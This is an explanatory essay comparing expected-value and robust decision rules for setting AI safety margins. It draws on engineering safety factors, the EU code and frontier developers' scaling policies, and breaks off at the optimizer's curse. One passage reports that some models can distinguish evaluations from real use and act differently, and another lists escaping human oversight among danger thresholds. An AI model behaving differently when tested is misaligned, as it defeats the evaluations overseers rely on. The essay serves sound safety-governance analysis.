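# Robust versus expected-value decision rules for AI safety margins

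## What a safety margin is and how a decision rule sets it

A safety margin is the gap a developer keeps between the danger it has measured in an AI model and the level of danger it considers unacceptable. The developer needs this gap because its tests may be wrong and the model may change after testing. If the margin is too small, a dangerous model gets through, but too large a margin holds back a useful one. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers several rules for setting the margin. Under an expected-value rule, the developer estimates how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be, then chooses the margin with the best average result, weighted by likelihood. Robust rules instead protect the developer against the worst case or against errors in its own estimates. The same test results can therefore lead to different margins, depending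 on the rule.

### Margins and thresholds

Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, gives the example of a bridge with a safety factor of 2, which the designer calculates to carry twice the heaviest load it will meet in practice. If that load is 500 tonnes, the bridge must be strong enough to carry 1,000 tonnes, and the spare 500 tonnes are its margin. In Hansson's sense, a margin is an added amount, such as the minimum distance between aircraft in flight, whereas a factor is a multiplier.

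For an AI model, the relevant limit is the danger threshold, the level of capability or risk at which the model is no longer acceptable without further safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 technology companies committed to setting such thresholds. The dangers include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyber attacks and models that escape human oversight. Developers often define their thresholds by capability, meaning what the model can do, because tests can measure it more directly than risk. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on who uses the model and how much harm follows.

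*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a process that starts with threat modeling, in which the developer identifies plausible ways someone could use a powerful model to cause harm. The developer then derives capability thresholds from these threats and designs "dangerous capability evaluations" to test whether a model is approaching a threshold. According to the paper, the thresholds will probably change because society adapts as AI improves.

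A developer that waited until its model reached the threshold would be relying on its tests to be free of error. With a margin, the developer stops or adds safeguards while the measured score is still some way below the threshold.

### Why a developer needs a margin

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with EU law on AI, calls for a safety margin to allow for tests that don't draw out a model's full capabilities, later gains in capability, and safeguards that fail.

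Tests can understate a model's capability because a model seldom shows everything it can do at the first attempt. Testers have to draw out its abilities with better prompts, extra tools or additional training, which they call elicitation. The evaluations in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reveal a crossed threshold only if testers have done enough elicitation. A tester with less skill or patience than a later attacker will record too low a score. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the expert report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and may act differently in each, which can add to the error.

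A model's capability can also grow after testing. The developer may train the model further, connect it to new tools or let it use more computing power on each answer, and the European Commission lists all of these as changes that can undermine an earlier finding that a model is acceptable. The extra computing power is easy to overlook because it doesn't alter the model itself.

The capability gap is the amount by which a model's true or later capability exceeds what the tests measured. Tests that understate capability and later growth in capability both add to this gap. A margin at least as large as the gap keeps the model from crossing the threshold. With a smaller margin, the model may cross it, and the developer will not be able to tell from the test scores.

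Safeguards can also fail. A developer may train its model to refuse certain requests, filter its outputs or restrict who gets access, but users find ways around such measures, and someone may switch them off. The risk at a given capability score can then be higher than the developer assumed, even if the score is exactly right. Raman and colleagues therefore want margins that allow for uncertainty in both the safeguards and the risk estimates.

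### Known probabilities, deep uncertainty and unlisted states

Decision theorists begin by listing states, which are ways the world might be that affect how an option turns out. A capability gap of a particular size is one example. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls the complete list the state space and treats it as the basic expression of what the decision maker does not know. The rules a developer can apply depend on what else it knows about the states.

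Sometimes a decision-maker knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes, as a gambler at a fair roulette wheel does. Hansson doubts that many other people do. He argues that outside textbook cases with dice, coins and roulette wheels, people who treat the probabilities as known are choosing to simplify the decision.

Under deep uncertainty, a term from operations research and engineering, the developer can list the states, but the evidence does not support definite probabilities for them. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, point out that deep uncertainty has many gradations and need not mean total ignorance. A developer might be confident that the chance of a large gap is between 1 and 10 per cent but have no grounds for preferring any figure in that range. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a separate level for such cases, between ordinary statistical uncertainty and the situation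 in which nobody can put a probability on any scenario.

Bridge designers face the same problem. Hansson notes that there are often too few measurements of a material's strength to tell which of two standard probability curves describes it. The curves give nearly the same estimates for typical samples but can differ enormously for extreme ones, such as the unusually weak pieces of steel that concern a designer worried about collapse.

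An unlisted state is a possibility that the decision maker has not described and can only group under "something else". Hansson says that safety factors guard against, among other things, failure mechanisms that engineers do not yet know about. Similarly, an AI developer could thoroughly test whether its model helps with any weapon on a list and still miss a route to harm that nobody has imagined. Manski acknowledges that standard decision theory does not address this problem, because it assumes the decision maker can list every state that could occur. Some definitions of deep uncertainty also cover unlisted states, but there is good reason to distinguish them from missing probabilities, because a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities can still require a list of states.

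### Five decision rules

A decision rule chooses an option based on the possible outcomes and what the decision maker knows about their likelihood. The developer's options are the safety margins it could keep. Let L(m, s) be the developer's loss if it keeps margin m and the true state is s. This loss includes any harm and the drawbacks of caution, such as delay.

Under the *expected-value rule*, the developer multiplies each loss L(m, s) by the probability p(s) of its state, adds up the results over all states for each margin, and takes the margin with the lowest total, Σ p(s) × L(m, s). *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, by Clausen and Cantwell, presents this as the classical account of rational choice. The probabilities may come from records of past cases, or they may be subjective, meaning they express how strongly the decision maker believes that each state is the true one.

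*Maximin* needs no probabilities. The developer finds the worst possible outcome of each margin and chooses the margin whose worst outcome is least bad. The name refers to maximising the minimum benefit. With losses instead of benefits, this means minimising the largest L(m, s).

*Minimax regret* also uses no probabilities, but the developer compares margins by regret rather than by loss. The regret of margin m in state s is L(m, s) minus the lowest loss any available margin would give in that state. The developer picks the margin whose largest regret across all states is smallest.

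Manski uses a medical case to show how maximin differs from minimax regret. A planner must give every patient the same treatment, A or B, and knows only a lower and an upper bound for the average benefit of each. Under maximin, the planner chooses the treatment with the higher lower bound. Under minimax regret, the planner compares the most that patients could lose by getting A when B was better (B's upper bound minus A's lower bound) with the most they could lose in the reverse case, and chooses the treatment with the smaller potential loss. This is equivalent to choosing the treatment whose range has the higher midpoint, so a treatment rejected under maximin for its poor lower bound can be chosen under minimax regret if its upper bound is high enough.

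*Worst-case expected value*, which philosophers also call MaxMinEU, suits a developer that has some information about probabilities but cannot settle on one distribution, meaning an assignment of probabilities to all the states. The developer collects every distribution it finds plausible, calculates each margin's expected value under the distribution least favourable to that margin, and chooses the margin with the highest result. If the collection holds only one distribution, this is the same as the expected-value rule. If it holds every possible distribution, the rule is the same as maximin, because one of the distributions puts all the probability on the worst state.

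*Robust satisficing* requires the developer to decide first what outcome would be good enough, and then to choose the margin that secures it under the widest range of errors or futures. That range can consist of states or, as Mogensen and Thorstad explain, of probability distributions under which the expected result has to be acceptable. Some practitioners define "good enough" as a limit on the loss itself, and others as low regret.

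### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer measures dangerous capability on a scale where the danger threshold is 100 points, and it can keep a margin of 10, 20 or 40 points. It stops when the measured score reaches 90, 80 or 60 respectively. Stopping earlier causes more delay and lost use, so the three margins lead to losses of 1, 3 and 8 units.

The developer does not know the capability gap. It has listed three possible states, a gap of 5, 15 or 30 points, and its best guess is that their probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. If the margin is 10 points and the gap is 15, a model that has just reached the stopping point scores 90 but has a true capability of 105, so the developer has passed the threshold without noticing. This happens whenever the gap is larger than the margin, and it adds a loss of 100 units to the loss from the margin itself.

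| Safety margin | Loss if the gap is 5 (probability 0.90) | Loss if the gap is 15 (probability 0.08) | Loss if the gap is 30 (probability 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 20 points | 3 | 3 | 103 |
| 40 points | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Each row shows the loss from one margin in the three states, and each column shows the losses from all the margins in a single state. A margin's regret in a state is its loss minus the lowest loss in that column. If the gap is 15 points, the 20-point margin has the lowest loss, 3, so the 10-point margin, with a loss of 101, has a regret of 101 − 3 = 98.

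Manski reports that decision theorists agree nobody should pick an option if some alternative is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. This principle rules out none of the margins in the table, because each has the lowest loss in one column. The 10-point margin does best if the gap is 5, the 20-point margin if it is 15, and the 40-point margin if it is 30. The developer has to decide how much weight each column deserves, and the five rules weight them differently.

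The developer also has to choose how to treat the probabilities. It might accept 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 as they stand, treat them as one plausible distribution among several, or set them aside as guesswork. The table has no column for a gap of 50 points, which would defeat even the largest margin, so the three 8s in the bottom row depend on the list of states being complete. The table also leaves out the possibility that safeguards fail.

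### The size of the margin and the choice of rule

A developer can arrive at a wide margin just by minimizing expected loss, so a wide margin does not by itself show that the decision rule is robust. Suppose the loss from passing the threshold in the example is 1,000 units instead of 100. The expected loss is then 1 + 0.10 × 1,000 = 101 for the 10-point margin, 3 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 23 for the 20-point margin, and 8 for the 40-point margin. The developer would keep the 40-point margin, the widest, without any special rule for the worst case.

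The inference also fails in the other direction. If the loss is again 100 and the developer finds evidence that rules out a gap of 30 points, the worst losses are 101 for the 10-point margin, 3 for the 20-point margin and 8 for the 40-point margin. Maximin, usually thought of as the most cautious of the rules, then selects the 20-point margin. Changing the stakes or the list of states can change the margin as much as changing the rule can.

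It is usually hard to tell how a familiar safety margin was set, since the same figure can fit more than one explanation. Clausen and Cantwell discuss the advice to drive at least three seconds behind the car in front. They think one might be able to reconstruct the figure by weighing travel time against the chance of a crash, but they suspect that it grew out of practice, and they also describe it as satisficing with respect to safety.

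Clausen and Cantwell stress that a rule can also serve as a decision method, which people follow step by step, or as a criterion of rightness, by which they judge a choice however it was made. A developer might keep a flat 20-point margin for every model without calculating anything. It could still defend this practice on expected-value grounds if it works about as well as full calculation would and takes far less effort. An opponent of expected-value rules could defend the same practice as protection against errors that no calculation would have caught.

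Engineers have more than one way to decide how much reserve strength a structure needs. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, compare the older practice of applying a factor or margin to the calculated maximum load with probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate the chances of failure and size the protection accordingly. They conclude that the two approaches complement each other. Two designers could use different approaches and choose the same thickness of steel, so an inspector could not identify the approach by measuring the steel. The inspector would need to know the states and losses each designer considered, and any probabilities they used.

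## How engineers and AI developers set margins in practice

Engineers have two methods for deciding how much spare strength to build in, the safety factor and the target failure probability. AI developers have borrowed from both, though they seldom express the resulting margin as a number.

### Safety factors

Builders were adding extra strength in antiquity, but Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* traces the first explicit safety factors in engineering to the 1860s. A safety factor is the load a structure can bear divided by the load engineers expect it to meet. US airworthiness rules set the standard factor for aircraft at 1.5, so if the heaviest load engineers expect a wing to meet in service is 100 tonnes, the wing has to withstand 150. The 1.5 figure was settled gradually, as manufacturers built more aircraft and gathered flight data, rather than derived from a single calculation.

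Structural engineers often use two safety factors, one for the load and one for the strength. In the simplified version that Clausen and Cantwell describe, the designer multiplies the load S by a factor γS, divides the strength R by a factor γR, and accepts the design if S × γS is no larger than R ÷ γR. Suppose, with invented figures, that a beam must carry 500 kilograms and can hold 1,000, and that the factors are 1.5 for load and 1.25 for strength. The load becomes 750 and the strength 800, so the beam passes. The design is usually more cautious than the factors alone suggest, because designers tend to enter a load that only 5 per cent of cases exceed and a strength that 95 per cent of samples exceed. An AI developer adds caution twice in a similar way when it takes a model's best score from many attempts and then keeps a margin on top of it.

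Toxicologists divide by a safety factor, whereas engineers multiply by one. In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed setting the acceptable daily intake of a food additive for people at one hundredth of a dose that did animals no harm. Regulators still divide by 100, which they now usually explain as a factor of 10 for the difference between animals and humans, multiplied by another 10 for differences among humans. Clausen and Cantwell list further factors, including one for incomplete data that runs from 1 to 100. According to *Safety Factors*, the total can reach 5,000 for substances that regulators believe to be severely toxic.

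Toxicologists therefore ask for more margin when the evidence is thin or the possible harm is severe. But better evidence doesn't always reduce the factor. Clausen and Cantwell point out that if scientists learn that a substance affects humans much more strongly than rats, the factor for that difference should rise above 10, even though there is now less uncertainty. An AI developer could likewise need a larger margin if better elicitation showed that its earlier tests had missed more than it assumed.

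Accounts differ on what a safety factor protects against. Hansson lists higher loads than expected, weaker materials, a faulty theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors*, which argues against the common approach, attributes most structural failures to human error and denies that safety factors cover it. Aircraft engineers also treat their safety factor of 1.5 as protection against external loads only, and deal with modelling errors and variable materials by other means. Part of the disagreement may be about the size of the mistake. Spare strength will make up for a small arithmetic error, but it won't save a bridge whose designer left out a critical connection. Similarly, a 20-point margin in an AI test might make up for a clumsy prompt and still be useless if the test measured the wrong skill.

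A safety factor also leaves the remaining risk unknown. If the risk from a chemical is proportional to the dose, dividing the dose by 100 divides the risk by 100. Otherwise, the risk may fall by more or less than that, and Hansson notes that nobody knows how risk changes with dose at very low doses. Similarly, an AI developer that doubles its margin from 10 points to 20 cannot conclude that it has halved the risk.

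### Target failure probabilities

Designers can instead start from the risk, deciding how often a structure may fail and then estimating what strength will keep it within that limit. The Netherlands has done this for its flood defences. Marijnissen and colleagues (2019) report that in January 2017 a fully probabilistic approach replaced national standards based on how often the water would exceed a given level. They also report that the Dutch Water Act was the first law to require such an approach across a whole country.

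*Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands* gives 1 in 100,000 as the proposed limit on the yearly risk of death by flooding for anyone living behind a flood defence. Engineers have to convert this limit on personal risk into a maximum failure probability for the dike. If a flood would kill 1 in every 100 residents (an invented figure), the dike may fail with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000 a year, because 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000. The same text puts the estimated failure probability of existing defences at around 1 in 100 a year, ten times too high in this example.

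A dike can fail in several ways, and any one of them is enough to let the water in. *Reliability-based requirements for flood defences* explains that engineers therefore give each failure mode a share of the total target probability of failure. They set the default shares on the cautious assumption that the modes never coincide, so that the separate probabilities add up. Designers can often keep their older models of each failure mode and put new safety factors into them. A modern safety factor may thus be derived from a target probability, which is one more reason why you can't tell from the finished structure how its designers reasoned.

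Doorn and Hansson write that probabilistic assessment helps engineers set priorities and judge how much a safety measure achieves, for example whether money would be better spent on a higher dike or a firmer one. In most applications, though, the uncertainties are too large for it to yield an objective probability of failure or an objective value for the damage. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. Similarly, Vrouwenvelder (2014) writes in *Reliability based structural design* that the probabilistic approach should in principle be able to handle every uncertainty, but that engineers in practice still add separate measures for robustness.

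Both methods can be tried on the invented example from the first section, in which the danger threshold is 100 points.

| Safety margin | Developer stops at | Safety factor (100 ÷ stopping score) | Probability that the gap exceeds the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 90 | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| 20 points | 80 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| 40 points | 60 | 1.67 | 0, if the list of gaps is complete |

A developer that used the aircraft factor of 1.5 would have to stop at about 67 points, and only the 40-point margin is wide enough for that. Applying the factor to these scores is dubious, because nobody can say that a model with 80 points is twice as dangerous as one with 40, in the way that ten tonnes is twice as heavy as five. If the developer added 100 points to every score and to the threshold, nothing real would change, but the factor for the 10-point margin would drop from 1.11 to 1.05. A margin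 expressed in points or as a probability would not change.

The developer would keep a margin of 20 points with a target probability of 5 per cent, or 40 points with a target of 1 per cent. The target sets the margin regardless of how bad a failure would be. The first section showed that the 40-point margin has the lowest expected loss if passing the threshold causes a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100. A developer with a 5 per cent target would keep 20 points in both cases unless it also tightened the target. The method still requires probabilities, too. If the chance of a 30-point gap were really 6 per cent instead of 2, the 20-point margin would miss the 5 per cent target, and the developer could not tell from its calculations.

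### The margin in the EU code

The most explicit margin requirement for AI developers comes from the voluntary EU code introduced in the first section. The code was published on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

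In that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues ask each signatory to define "systemic risk tiers" for its model. Systemic risks are, roughly, the large-scale risks of the most capable models. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, though the signatory may add other measures such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that reaches a higher tier. That estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

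Under Measure 4.1, a signatory deciding whether a risk is acceptable must apply its tiers with a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must take account of the three uncertainties from the first section: errors in testing, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail. On errors in testing, the measure mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as well as weak elicitation. A developer could check that accuracy by comparing its test scores from a year ago with what users later got the same models to do, then base its margin on the differences.

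The clause doesn't specify the margin's size, a decision rule, or how far the margin should cover each uncertainty. A developer can take account of a 30-point gap and still judge it too unlikely to guard against. In the invented example, one developer could call the 20-point margin appropriate because its chance of failure is only 2 per cent, while another could keep 40 points and call that appropriate because none of the listed gaps would make it fail.

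When a developer combines the three uncertainties, it can also adopt a decision rule without meaning to. Suppose it allows 10 points for each, expressing the failure of safeguards in points for simplicity. If it adds the allowances, it gets a margin of 30 points, enough to cover all three errors at their full size at the same time. If it treats them as independent random errors, the usual statistical formula gives the square root of 10² + 10² + 10², or about 17 points. The smaller figure is valid only if the errors are unrelated. They may be related, because an attacker skilled enough to draw out abilities that the testers missed may also be good at getting around the safeguards. The developer could therefore comply fully with the clause and get either margin from the same three allowances.

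Other parts of the chapter don't settle the matter. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may use labels such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers. An expected-value calculation requires numbers, so a developer that uses only labels has not done one. A separate principle, proportionality, ties the degree of scrutiny to the size of the risk.

The chapter's introductory recitals also invoke the precautionary principle, especially where the evidence is too limited or too poor to assess a systemic risk fully. They conclude only that developers should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when identifying systemic risks, not that they should follow a worst-case rule. The principle therefore adds to the risks a developer considers without specifying how wide a margin to keep against any of them.

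The reporting duty may have more effect. Under Measure 7.2, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, including details of its safety margins. It must also state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold and describe how it reached its decision. A developer that keeps 20 points would have to explain why it chose that number, and an official could ask which gaps it had considered and how likely it thought they were. The inspector in the first section had no such record and could only measure the steel. How much officials learn from a justification will depend on how much detail they require.

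METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, hosts a template that companies can adapt when they write a framework to satisfy the code (METR, 2025). The template lists "appropriate safety margins" among the features of a developer's evaluations, and the developer compares the results with the risk tiers. A company that copied this wording would still have to define the margin.

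### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow for error

The leading developers had their own frameworks before the EU code appeared. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes the triggers they use. Anthropic assigns its models AI Safety Levels, OpenAI classifies dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical", and Google DeepMind watches for Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one of these, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards. These triggers are danger thresholds in the sense used here, but they do not specify how far below the threshold the developer should act.

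Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set a numerical margin in effective compute, a measure of the computing power used in training that also counts improvements in training methods. Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and to set the warning level so that the model would still be a sixfold increase away from the danger threshold. A model that barely passed one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 below the danger threshold. Multiples of computing power are meaningful, as multiples of a weight in tonnes are, because computing power has a true zero, unlike a test score.

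The sixfold buffer was a safety factor, with the usual weaknesses. It covered growth through further training between tests and left little room for other errors. If the testers had missed an ability, Anthropic could not have used a multiple of effective compute to work out how far off they were. The policy also didn't assign probabilities to different rates of growth or weigh the drawbacks of delay against the harm it might prevent, as an expected-value calculation would.

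In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the buffer with a judgement by its testers, who now had to show that a model's capabilities were sufficiently far below the threshold. They also had to forecast informally how much further training and better elicitation might raise the results before the next round of tests. The fourfold increase remained only as one of the triggers for new tests. Testers can base a forecast on more than computing power and revise it as the evidence changes. But "sufficiently far" raises the same question as "appropriate" in the EU code, and a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a multiple. Anthropic revised the policy again in 2026, when it also changed its commitment to pause development.

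Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a similar structure. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and to design early-warning tests that would leave an adequate buffer before a model reached a critical level. The framework didn't specify the size of the buffer, which has to be at least as large as the capability a model can gain between tests. A company that tests twice as often can therefore manage with a smaller buffer, if nothing else changes.

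OpenAI's 2025 framework has no numerical buffer of this kind either. It allows for error mostly in how OpenAI classifies a model when the evidence is incomplete.

Of the three approaches, Anthropic's old buffer came closest to an engineer's safety factor. The early-warning tests and the informal forecasts fit robust satisficing better, because the developer sets a level it considers safe enough and looks for assurance that the model will stay below it. This reading is an inference, because in these versions none of the three companies gives the states, losses and probabilities a reader would need to work out which rule it follows. A developer that had done an expected-value calculation without disclosing it could have published the same text.

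### Acting when a danger cannot be excluded

A developer can also keep a margin by applying stronger safeguards unless it can show that a model doesn't need them. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as High for biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was the company's test for High. In May 2025 Anthropic had similarly placed Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed the stricter protections. In 2026 OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks, acting as if its models had levels of capability that it could not rule out.

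These decisions look like maximin, because the developer finds a bad state that it cannot rule out from its evidence and acts as though that state were real. In the invented example, a developer that could not rule out a 30-point gap would keep the 40-point margin, however unlikely the gap was.

The width of the margin then depends on how improbable a gap must be before the developer treats it as ruled out. If the threshold is 5 per cent, the 30-point gap, at 2 per cent, no longer counts, and the 20-point margin is enough. "Cannot rule out" is then equivalent to a target failure probability. If the developer insists on certainty, it can never rule out anything, since no finite set of tests can prove that a model lacks an ability. Any workable standard lies somewhere in between.

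The burden of a precaution matters too. OpenAI and Anthropic both released their 2025 models with extra safeguards instead of withholding them. Filtering some answers about biology is a small enough burden that a developer doesn't need a special rule for the worst case to justify it. If the safeguards sacrifice 2 units of value and would prevent a loss of 100, the expected-value rule favours them as soon as the probability of that loss exceeds 2 per cent. Telling the two rules apart would require a case in which precaution was expensive and the danger improbable, such as a developer withholding a profitable model because of a remote possibility of harm.

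### Why there is no common method

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) examines how well older industries' standards for planning for risk carry over to advanced AI. It observes that most standards written for AI predate general-purpose models, and that developers' emerging practices often fit poorly with established risk management or may even undermine it. It divides the unsolved problems into those where scientists have not reached a consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established frameworks, and those where companies fail to do what everyone agrees they should.

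The safety margin could fall under more than one of these headings. No one has established how large it should be, which is a gap in the science. But a company that signed the EU code and reported no margin would be failing to do what it had agreed to, and it could fix that without further research.

Ziosi and colleagues also note that safety standards for other products can include goals such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life". This is a robust requirement. An engineer can apply it without knowing how likely each failure is, by assuming that each part fails in turn and checking that the failure would not kill anyone. For AI, it might mean that a model must remain acceptable if either its tests understated its capability or its safeguards failed, but not necessarily if both happened. A developer could check this against a list of failures, but the check would miss any failure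 not on the list. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Mengesha instead recommends Robust Decision Making, in which analysts test a policy in hundreds of plausible futures to find where it fails. He argues that methods that predict first and act afterwards work badly when the predictions are contested. They lead either to deadlock, because people cannot agree on the assumptions, or to overconfidence in a plan that fails when the future turns out differently. For a safety margin, the analysts would vary the capability gap, the rate of improvement and the reliability of safeguards, and look for the combinations in which each margin fails. They would still have to decide which of those combinations were worth guarding against.

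Mengesha's paper is mainly about how companies and governments would coordinate once prevention had failed, and it does not test the method on a developer's margin. It does point out that written triggers limit what managers can do later, which gives companies under competitive pressure a reason to keep them vague. If a trigger goes off too often, people stop believing in it and press for a looser one. If it goes off too late, harm can build up before anyone notices. Leaving the margin unnumbered lets a company avoid an embarrassing false alarm, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell when the company has used the margin up.

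## The case for expected value

Under the expected-value rule, a company has to explain the size of its safety margin, because the margin follows from probabilities and losses that the company must write down. A company that doesn't put a number on its margin never has to explain why it isn't twice as wide, or half as wide. Some supporters derive the rule from axioms about consistent choice, which a later section examines. The practical case for the rule rests on what a developer can do with the written numbers.

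### From probabilities to a margin

In the invented example from the first section, each margin leads to a fixed loss from delay, plus 100 units if the gap is larger than the margin. The expected losses are:

- 10 points: 1 + 0.10 × 100 = 11 units
- 20 points: 3 + 0.02 × 100 = 5 units
- 40 points: 8 units, since none of the listed gaps exceeds the margin

The developer keeps the 20-point margin. Widening it to 40 points would add 5 units of delay and remove the expected harm from a 30-point gap, which is 100 units multiplied by the probability of that gap. The two amounts are equal at a probability of 5 per cent, so the developer moves to 40 points only if new evidence raises the probability of the 30-point gap above that level and makes the 5-point gap correspondingly less likely.

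This switching point makes the decision easy to challenge. Two colleagues who put the probability at 1 and 4 per cent don't need to agree, because both figures lead to 20 points. A critic who wants 40 points has to argue that the probability is above 5 per cent, or that the harm is larger than the developer assumed. At a probability of 2 per cent, the 20-point margin has the lowest expected loss for any harm between 25 and 250 units, so the critic would have to argue for a harm above 250.

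The rule also measures delay and harm in the same units. With a 40-point margin the developer loses 5 units more than it would with 20, and in 98 cases out of 100 it gets nothing in return. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, makes the same complaint about regulators who try to eliminate the worst case. He calls this "a terrible idea" in general because it will probably reduce well-being. He allows exceptions for worst cases that are bad and fairly likely, and for those that are improbable but so bad that removing them still has a net benefit on average. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already favours removing both kinds, so a regulator needs no special rule for them. Sunstein also sees a case for maximin when very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, or when nobody can assign probabilities.

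A developer that makes many such decisions has another reason to use averages. Over 100 independent decisions like the one in the example, it should expect to lose about 500 units in total with 20-point margins, 800 with 40-point margins and 1,100 with 10-point margins. The 500 units include the losses from two expected occasions on which a model passes the threshold. This reasoning works only if the developer and everyone else can survive those occasions and the developer can go on to make the remaining decisions. It does not apply to a single irreversible choice.

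### What another test is worth

The same calculation can estimate the value of further testing. If the developer could learn the exact gap before choosing, it would keep 10, 20 or 40 points, depending on the gap, and its expected loss would be 0.90 × 1 + 0.08 × 3 + 0.02 × 8 = 1.3 units instead of 5. Perfect knowledge of the gap is therefore worth 3.7 units, and no real test of the gap can be worth more.

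Real tests make mistakes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an extra round of elicitation raises an alarm in 80 per cent of cases where the gap is 30 points and in 10 per cent of all other cases. The probability of an alarm is then 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.114. After an alarm, the probability of a 30-point gap is 0.016 ÷ 0.114, or about 14 per cent. This is well above the switching point, so the developer widens the margin to 40. If there is no alarm, the probability falls below half a per cent and the developer keeps the margin at 20. Calculated before the result is known, the extra round lowers the developer's expected loss from 5 units to about 4, so it is worth doing if it adds less than about 1 unit of loss itself.

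Now suppose that the test catches only 20 per cent of the 30-point gaps, with the same rate of false alarms. An alarm would raise the probability of such a gap to about 4 per cent, and the developer would keep a 20-point margin whatever the result. The test provides some information about the model, but it is worth nothing for this decision. A developer with a limited testing budget can therefore pay for the evaluations whose results could change the margin.

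Maximin gives no comparable guidance. In the example, even a perfect test would have no value under maximin, because the worst possible result is a 30-point gap, and the developer would then lose the same 8 units as without testing.

### A formula for the margin

The example has only three gaps and three margins. A developer that can choose any margin, and has a probability distribution for the gap, can find the best margin from a short formula if it is willing to make harm proportional to the size of the error. (In the table, by contrast, passing the threshold leads to the same 100 units of harm whether the true capability is 101 or 120.)

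Let G be the capability gap and m the margin. If the gap is larger than the margin, each point of shortfall costs c_u. If the margin is larger than the gap, each point of excess costs c_o in unnecessary delay. The expected loss is

c_u × E[max(G − m, 0)] + c_o × E[max(m − G, 0)],

where E stands for the probability-weighted average. Consider what happens when the developer adds one very small step to the margin. With probability P(G ≤ m) the margin was already wide enough, and the step adds c_o per point. With probability 1 − P(G ≤ m) the margin was too narrow, and the step saves c_u per point. Widening is worthwhile as long as the expected saving is greater than the expected addition, so the developer should stop where they are equal:

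c_o × P(G ≤ m) = c_u × (1 − P(G ≤ m)), which gives P(G ≤ m) = c_u ÷ (c_u + c_o).

The best margin is therefore a quantile of the gap, the value that the gap stays below with a given probability. Operations researchers use the same formula to decide how many copies a newspaper seller should order when both unsold copies and missed sales lose money.

If a point of shortfall is 99 times as bad as a point of excess, the best margin is the 99th percentile of the gap. Suppose the gap is normally distributed with a mean of 10 points. With a standard deviation of 8, the best margin is 10 + 2.33 × 8, about 28.6 points. With a standard deviation of 16, it is about 47.2.

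| Cost of a point of shortfall relative to a point of excess | Best margin, standard deviation 8 | Best margin, standard deviation 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 20.3 points | 30.5 points |
| 99 to 1 | 28.6 points | 47.2 points |
| 999 to 1 | 34.7 points | 59.4 points |

The expected gap is 10 points throughout the table. A developer that knew the gap was exactly 10 would keep a margin of 10. The margins in the table are larger because the gap is uncertain and too small a margin does more harm than too large a one. A developer can therefore use expected value and still get a larger margin when its tests are less reliable. In this table, doubling the standard deviation from 8 to 16 at a ratio of 99 to 1 adds more than 18 points, while making the harm ten times worse adds only about 6. Under these assumptions, time may be better spent debating the accuracy of the tests than the exact size of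 the harm.

How uncertainty affects the best margin depends on which error is worse. If the two errors were equally bad, the best margin would be the median gap, 10 points, however uncertain the developer was. If excess were the worse error, more uncertainty would shrink the margin.

The formula also corrects a flaw in the target-probability method from the previous section, which kept the same target however bad a failure would be. The formula sets the acceptable probability of a shortfall at c_o ÷ (c_u + c_o), which falls as the harm from a shortfall grows. When c_u is 99 times c_o, the acceptable probability is 1 per cent.

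### The optimizer's curse

The expected losses of 11, 5 and 8 units are estimates, and the lowest of several estimates tends to be too low. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even if each estimate is right on average.

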